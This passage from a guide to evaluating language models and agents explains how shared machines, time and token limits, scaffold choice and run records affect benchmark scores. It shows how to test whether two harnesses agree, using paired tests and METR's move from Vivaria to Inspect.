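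### When containers share a machine

A container that runs out of memory usually leaves an error in the log, but one that is short of processor time just runs more slowly, so the harness may record only a timeout.

Suppose a machine has 32 processor cores, and a task needs 30 minutes of model calls and 20 minutes of compiling on four cores. With eight containers, each gets four cores and the task takes 50 minutes, within the 60-minute limit. If the evaluator runs 16 containers to finish sooner and they all compile at once, each gets two cores. Compiling then takes about 40 minutes, so the task takes about 70 and the agent fails because it exceeds the limit.

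Reserving cores for each container prevents this, although containers may still compete for the disk and the network. The memory available to a container can also depend on load when limits are flexible. If a container may use three times its guaranteed memory, the extra is available only while other containers aren't using it. Two runs with identical settings can then crash a different number of times because one evaluator packed more containers onto each machine.

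None of these studies measured how large this effect is. Anthropic lists the number of parallel runs among the factors that can affect a score. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's service responds more slowly when it is busy. Evaluators can check their set-up by running some tasks alone and again at full load, then comparing running times and timeouts.

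### Limits on time, steps and tokens

An agent can keep trying indefinitely, so every benchmark needs a limit. The choice of limit affects which agents fail.

| Limit | What it counts | What can make it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | All the time since the task began | A slow service, rate limits or a busy machine |
| Working time | Elapsed time minus failed calls and queueing | A slow model or a busy machine |
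| Steps | Messages or turns | A scaffold that works in small steps |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | A scaffold that resends long histories |

Harbor-Index limits elapsed time, typically to 1.2 times what the fastest leading model needed. A model that works correctly but at half the speed of the fastest one therefore fails. Of the 1,476 runs, 453 timed out without an answer. On matched tasks, the timeout rate was 42% with Terminus-2 and 26% with the other scaffolds, so speed accounts for part of the scaffold effect on this benchmark.

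Inspect's working limit excludes retries and time spent waiting for a container to become available. It still counts the time a command spends running, even if a busy machine slows it down. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Errors and Limits*, Inspect can't detect retries inside some companies' software, so working time includes them.

Step limits don't depend on speed, but a step has no standard size. Inspect's message limit counts the results of commands as well as the model's own messages. If a conversation starts with two messages and each command gets one result, a limit of 30 messages allows about 14 commands, while a limit of 30 turns would allow 30. Scaffolds also divide the same work differently. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 38.5 requests per task in Nanobot and between 9.4 and 15.0 in the other six scaffolds. It needed more than 40 requests on 85 tasks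 in Nanobot and on none elsewhere. A cap of 40 would have cut off only Nanobot, even though 51 of those 85 runs ended with a score of at least 0.8. (The actual cap was 150 turns.)

Token limits are closest to a limit on cost. They don't depend on the machine's speed, but the total grows quickly because the scaffold normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds $a$ tokens, the model reads a total of about

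$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in $n$ steps. With 2,000 tokens per step, 100 steps take 10.1 million and 200 steps take 40.2 million. A scaffold that shortens old messages can therefore get many more steps from the same budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes separate limits for repeated text that the service has cached (20 million tokens) and for everything else (2 million). The scaffold tells the model how much remains after every turn, and Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

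A token limit doesn't stop a command that hangs, so a time limit is also needed. It can be generous. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Its developers chose the memory and processor limits by Anthropic's method, running tasks with ample resources and then finding limits that didn't affect the scores. Any later change to these limits counts as a new major version, and everyone has to run its tasks again. Without a token limit, however, models can use very different numbers of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion on its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

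### One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each

As with sampling settings, evaluators can use the same scaffold for every model or give each model the one that suits it. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do.

The strongest argument for a common scaffold is that it prevents differences in engineering effort from looking like differences between models. If one company tunes its scaffold for a year and another doesn't, and each model is tested with its own company's scaffold, evaluators can't tell from the scores which model is better. A simple public scaffold can also stay the same for years, whereas companies frequently update their products. Epoch AI points out that some products adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't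 see or correct.

The argument for testing each model in the scaffold that suits it best is that no common scaffold is neutral. An evaluator who tested every model in Goose would conclude that Qwen3.8-27B is nearly useless for office work, although it scores 65.1 in OpenCode. People who use a model can choose a scaffold that suits it. Using the best scaffold is especially important when testing whether a model can do a task at all, since a failure caused by a missing tool is little evidence that it can't.

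CAIS chose a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and published its SWE-Bench Pro scores next to the developers' own:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2, run by CAIS | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| As reported by the developer | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Claude leads by 6.2 points in the first row and GPT-5.4 by 4.3 in the second. The scaffold explains only part of the reversal, because CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and got 54.7%, still 3 points below OpenAI's figure. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect on OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with Terminus-2 and 52.1% with Codex, so its gap to the full GPT-5.4 shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. A buyer deciding whether the larger model is worth its price would reach a different conclusion with each scaffold.

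Choosing the best scaffold for each model also biases its score upward if the evaluator publishes the same scores they used to choose. Suppose seven scaffolds are equally good for a model and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, slightly less than Bjarnason and colleagues found. The highest of the seven scores will be about 2 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested in only one scaffold will not have this bias.

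Yao and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing scaffolds on one set of tasks and measuring the benefit on another. Choosing a scaffold for each model, instead of using the same one for all, changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Most of the apparent benefit of matching scaffolds to models therefore disappeared for average scores on new tasks, although a bad match such as Qwen and Goose is still worth avoiding.

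An evaluator with the resources should run each model both with a common scaffold and with its own best scaffold, as Shi and colleagues did. If the same model leads in both comparisons, the choice of policy doesn't affect the conclusion. If the leader changes, the common-scaffold results better support a claim about the models, while the best-scaffold results are more useful for choosing a product.

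## What to record, and how to test whether two harnesses agree

When two runs of the same benchmark give different scores, the quickest way to find the cause is to compare their run records, the stored descriptions of everything that produced each score. Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts, because someone who reconstructs it afterward may leave out the setting that changed the score.

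### One completed record

This is the record of an invented GPQA-Diamond run. For each field, the last column gives one problem that comparing its values between two runs could expose.

| Field | Recorded value | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | gpt-oss-120b, revision 3f9c1e2 | New files under the same name |
| Chat template | Hash beginning 8b41 | A missing marker before the answer |
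| Questions | Dataset revision d07a5b1, list of 198 IDs in order | Corrected, missing or repeated questions |
| Prompts | Hash of all 198 texts, no solved examples | A changed instruction or option order |
| Harness and benchmark | Inspect 0.3.287, benchmark version 2-A | A repaired adapter |
| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0, hash of the container | A hidden penalty or extra token |
| Hardware and precision | One H100, 4-bit weights | Different rounding |
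| Attention and caches | FlashAttention, prefix cache on, response cache off | Copied repeats |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 1, seed 1 | A default that nobody chose |
| Length | High effort, limit of 100,000 tokens, 1 answer truncated | Answers cut off before the end |
| Scoring | Letter after "ANSWER:", 2 unreadable answers counted as wrong | An unexpected answer format |
| Failures | 3 calls retried, 0 questions dropped, run not resumed | Missing hard questions |
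| Result | 153 of 198 correct (77.3%), standard error 3.0 points | A different way of averaging |
| Files | Hashes of the answers and verdicts | Later edits |

Verma recommends recording exact revisions and hashes for the model, the template and the questions, rather than names alone, because the files behind a name can change. Verma also recommends an automatic check that rejects records with a movable label such as "main" or without a scorer version. The check should also examine the recorded values. In Verma's sample record, which is only illustrative, the hash of the chat template is that of an empty file. A harness that failed to find the template could record the same hash, and a check for blank fields would accept it.

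For each setting, the record should include both the value the evaluator requested and the value the engine used, because an adapter may have removed or replaced the requested value.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the scheme for benchmark versions. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when only the way of calling the benchmark is different. In February 2026, MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning competitions, went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because its maintainers raised a timeout to six minutes. To compare a model tested on version 3 with one tested on version 4, an evaluator has to rerun one of them on the other's version.

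A complete record lets someone else repeat the run but doesn't guarantee the same text. For an exact replay, Verma adds the timing and order of the requests, the batches the engine formed, the starting state of its cache, and a copy of the software environment.

### Providers, routers and judges

Evaluators who use a provider can't record the engine or the hardware. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every parameter, and any revision or system fingerprint in the response. A fingerprint is a code that lets users notice when the company changes its system. Evaluators who use a router should also record the routing policy, whether retries or fallbacks were on, and which provider and model answered each request. If they record only one provider for the whole run, readers could miss, for example, that a third of the requests went to a service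 with a lower output limit.

If a model judges the answers, the record needs separate entries for that judge. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves a folder for each run, containing the judge's prompt, the limits on answer length, and whether the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Its scores can be reproduced from this record. For several benchmarks, however, JudgeArena replaces the original judge prompts with its own, so its scores are not comparable with those benchmarks' published leaderboards.

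### What Every Eval Ever can and can't recover

Most published scores come with far less information. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results and a public database of them. The database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results translated from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that it holds about 230,000 results.

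Each run has one structured file that lists the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, the scores, and whether higher scores are better. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for every question. Converters translate logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format.

Translation can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues averaged across the 31 formats, weighting each equally, and found that 23% of results included the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the platform that ran the model. When every result is weighted equally instead, 98% lack the platform, so the largest sources must be among the least complete. The format leaves unknown settings blank instead of assuming defaults.

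When results conflict, the database keeps both. For example, it can list the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B that Hugging Face investigated in 2023, along with the harness that produced each one.

Batzner and colleagues also compared two programs that measure perplexity on the same text. Both start from the same total $L$, the negative log-probability of the whole text, but one divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words:

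$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}} \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

| Model | Per token (GPTQ's script) | Per word (lm-evaluation-harness) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Lower perplexity is better. Llama 2's perplexity is half of OPT's when measured per token but 72% of OPT's when measured per word. The figures imply that Llama 2's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's about 1.05, so each of Llama 2's tokens covers less text and is easier to predict. Anyone who has the token and word counts can convert one measure into the other, but not from a record that labels the score only as "perplexity".

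In another test, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's official ones, question by question. On WikiFact, about 92% of the scores were identical, which is consistent with random sampling. On a reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and scored zero, while its new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. On a third benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common because a change in the data software had reordered the rows from which HELM selects its examples, so their averages weren't comparable. The records showed all these differences, but without details of the serving software, they aren't always enough to identify the cause.

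### Two harnesses on the same 198 questions

Suppose the model in the record above gets 153 of the 198 questions right in harness A and 147 in harness B, or 77.3% and 74.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.0 points. If the scores came from two unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be $3.0 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 4.3 points, and a gap of 3.0 would be unremarkable. But both harnesses used the same questions, so an evaluator can compare the verdicts one by one:

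| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 141 | 12 |
| A wrong | 6 | 39 |

The 180 questions with the same verdict in both harnesses don't contribute to the gap. Only the other 18 do. If neither harness had an advantage, each of those 18 would be equally likely to favor A or B, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, also called McNemar's exact test, calculates how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6, in either direction:

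$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{18}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.24$$

A split like this would happen about one time in four by chance, so it is weak evidence of a difference. The same two averages could also have come from other splits:

| Only A right | Only B right | Gap | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 points | 0.03 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.0 points | 0.24 |
| 40 | 34 | 3.0 points | 0.56 |

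The last row is roughly what would happen if solving a question in A made the model neither more nor less likely to solve it in B. Someone who compares only the averages has to assume this, and can miss a consistent difference like the one in the first row.

Inspect Evals suggests treating differences within about twice the standard error as noise. This is a reasonable quick check when only averages are available, but it can miss real changes on a shared set of questions. For example, the rerun in the first section would count as noise, even though all 20 changed verdicts went from wrong to right.

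### What repeats add

Some of the 18 changed verdicts may come from sampling rather than the harness, because the model runs at temperature 1. The evaluator can check this by running harness A twice. If 17 verdicts change between those runs, the 18 changes between A and B are about what sampling alone would produce. If only two change, most of the 18 probably come from the harness, even though the paired test found no significant gap. B may help on some questions and hurt on others, so the evaluator should read the answers whose verdicts changed.

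Repeats also make the estimate of the gap more precise. With 18 random changes, its standard error is $\sqrt{18}/198$, or 2.1 points. Five repeats in each harness would reduce this to about 1 point, a third of the gap if it stayed at 3.0. The evaluator should average the repeats for each question and test the 198 differences. Treating five repeats as 990 separate questions could count one fault five times, for example if B always cuts off the answer to the same question.

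Repeating a run more times doesn't remove a systematic difference between engines, so Pape and colleagues recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from variation between engines.

For larger comparisons, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a regression model that estimates how difficult each question is and divides the variation in scores among its sources. They apply it to data from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work, says the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

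### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equivalent"

A $p$ of 0.24 doesn't show that the harnesses agree. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.1 to 7.2 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a 7-point advantage for A. A test with little data can rarely detect a difference. If only five verdicts change between harnesses, $p$ can't fall below 0.06, even when all five change in the same direction.

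To show equivalence, the evaluator first has to choose the smallest gap that would matter, such as 2 points. The harnesses pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and 2. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level, both a gap of 2 points or more in A's favor and one in B's favor. In the example, the interval is −0.5 to 6.5, so the data are insufficient to show either equivalence or a difference.

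If there is no true gap and 9% of verdicts change, as they do here, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,950 questions, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198. If the changes come from random sampling, about ten repeats in each harness would give the same precision for these particular questions. That is enough for an evaluator who wants to keep using the same benchmark in a new harness.

Equivalent averages can still hide errors that cancel out, so the evaluator should also check how many verdicts changed.

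### Moving a benchmark to another harness

An evaluator can find many of the differences between two harnesses without any statistics, and most of them without running the model. The cheapest checks should therefore come first:

1. Compare the prompts byte by byte. Both harnesses send every question to a small fake server that stores the requests, and the evaluator compares the text and the settings. It's best to match questions by their content, because the two harnesses may number them differently. For a local engine, the evaluator should also compare the tokens the model receives, since the engine may add one.
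2. Rescore frozen answers. The new harness scores the answers that the old one saved. Nothing here is random, so each changed verdict has a cause in the scoring code. The set should include empty, truncated and oddly formatted answers, because ordinary ones rarely expose a fault.
3. Rerun the model. The evaluator runs the old harness at least twice and the new one at least once, with the same weights and engine, then compares the changes between the old runs with the changes between old and new.

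Suppose the new harness adds a blank line to all 198 prompts and marks four correct answers wrong because their letters are in bold. The evaluator finds both problems in steps 1 and 2 and fixes them. In step 3, 16 verdicts change between two runs of the old harness, and 18 change between the old harness and the new one. An evaluator who started with step 3 might have seen 22 changes, with no way to tell the four scoring errors from the effects of sampling.

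Sometimes the prompts have to differ, for example because the new harness uses a model's native format for tool calls. Verma recommends stating whether a comparison used a common prompt or each model's own template, since the two measure different things. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but letting the purpose of the evaluation determine how strictly to standardize prompts and settings. Identical scoring isn't always fair, as the extractors that favored boxed answers showed, but it is clearly right for a migration, which is meant to continue an existing series of scores.

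NAAIMES also recommends recording every adjustment to the procedure, with the reason and the effect on results. If an evaluator tries six prompts in the new harness and keeps the one whose score is closest to the old one, the evaluator should also record the other five. The guidance builds on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026. NAAIMES still linked to the draft version in July.

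With agents, the evaluator can compare only the first request exactly, because each later request depends on what the model has done so far. The evaluator can still compare the tool definitions and rescore saved final states, but has to rely more on reruns.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a migration of this kind. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at it half the time. In January 2026 it announced that it had moved from Vivaria, a harness it developed in 2023, to Inspect. It had also expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Comparing the old published figures with the new ones would have mixed the two changes, so METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses:

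| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The confidence intervals overlap heavily. For o3, they run from 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and from 39 to 150 in Inspect. But METR points out that these intervals include uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and both harnesses used the same tasks. When METR compared success rates task by task with a paired test, it found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR attributes this to the two models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, which changed together with the harness. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these changes and can't isolate the effect of switching to Inspect.

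Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34%, but its success rates did not differ significantly. A strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, and the old set had only 14 that take a human eight hours or more, so the rise could be noise. These results do not show that the two harnesses are equivalent for this model, because METR tested for a difference, not equivalence.

METR also compared the harnesses on each task. Success rates were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three. With just five models per task, these tests could detect only large effects. METR read the outliers and found no systematic pattern.

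METR ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, and each model's two horizons differed by no more than 3 minutes. o3 now did slightly better in Inspect, with a horizon of 119 minutes compared with 116. METR had removed or revised 68 of the old tasks, which may be why o3's earlier disadvantage disappeared.

METR tested five models on the old tasks in the new harness, so readers can follow the two changes separately for those models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes with the change of harness, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, but it wasn't one of the five, so readers can't divide its increase between the two changes.

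METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The new estimates for o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 come from Vivaria, where METR ran the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. Evaluators planning to migrate should run both harnesses while the older models are still available.
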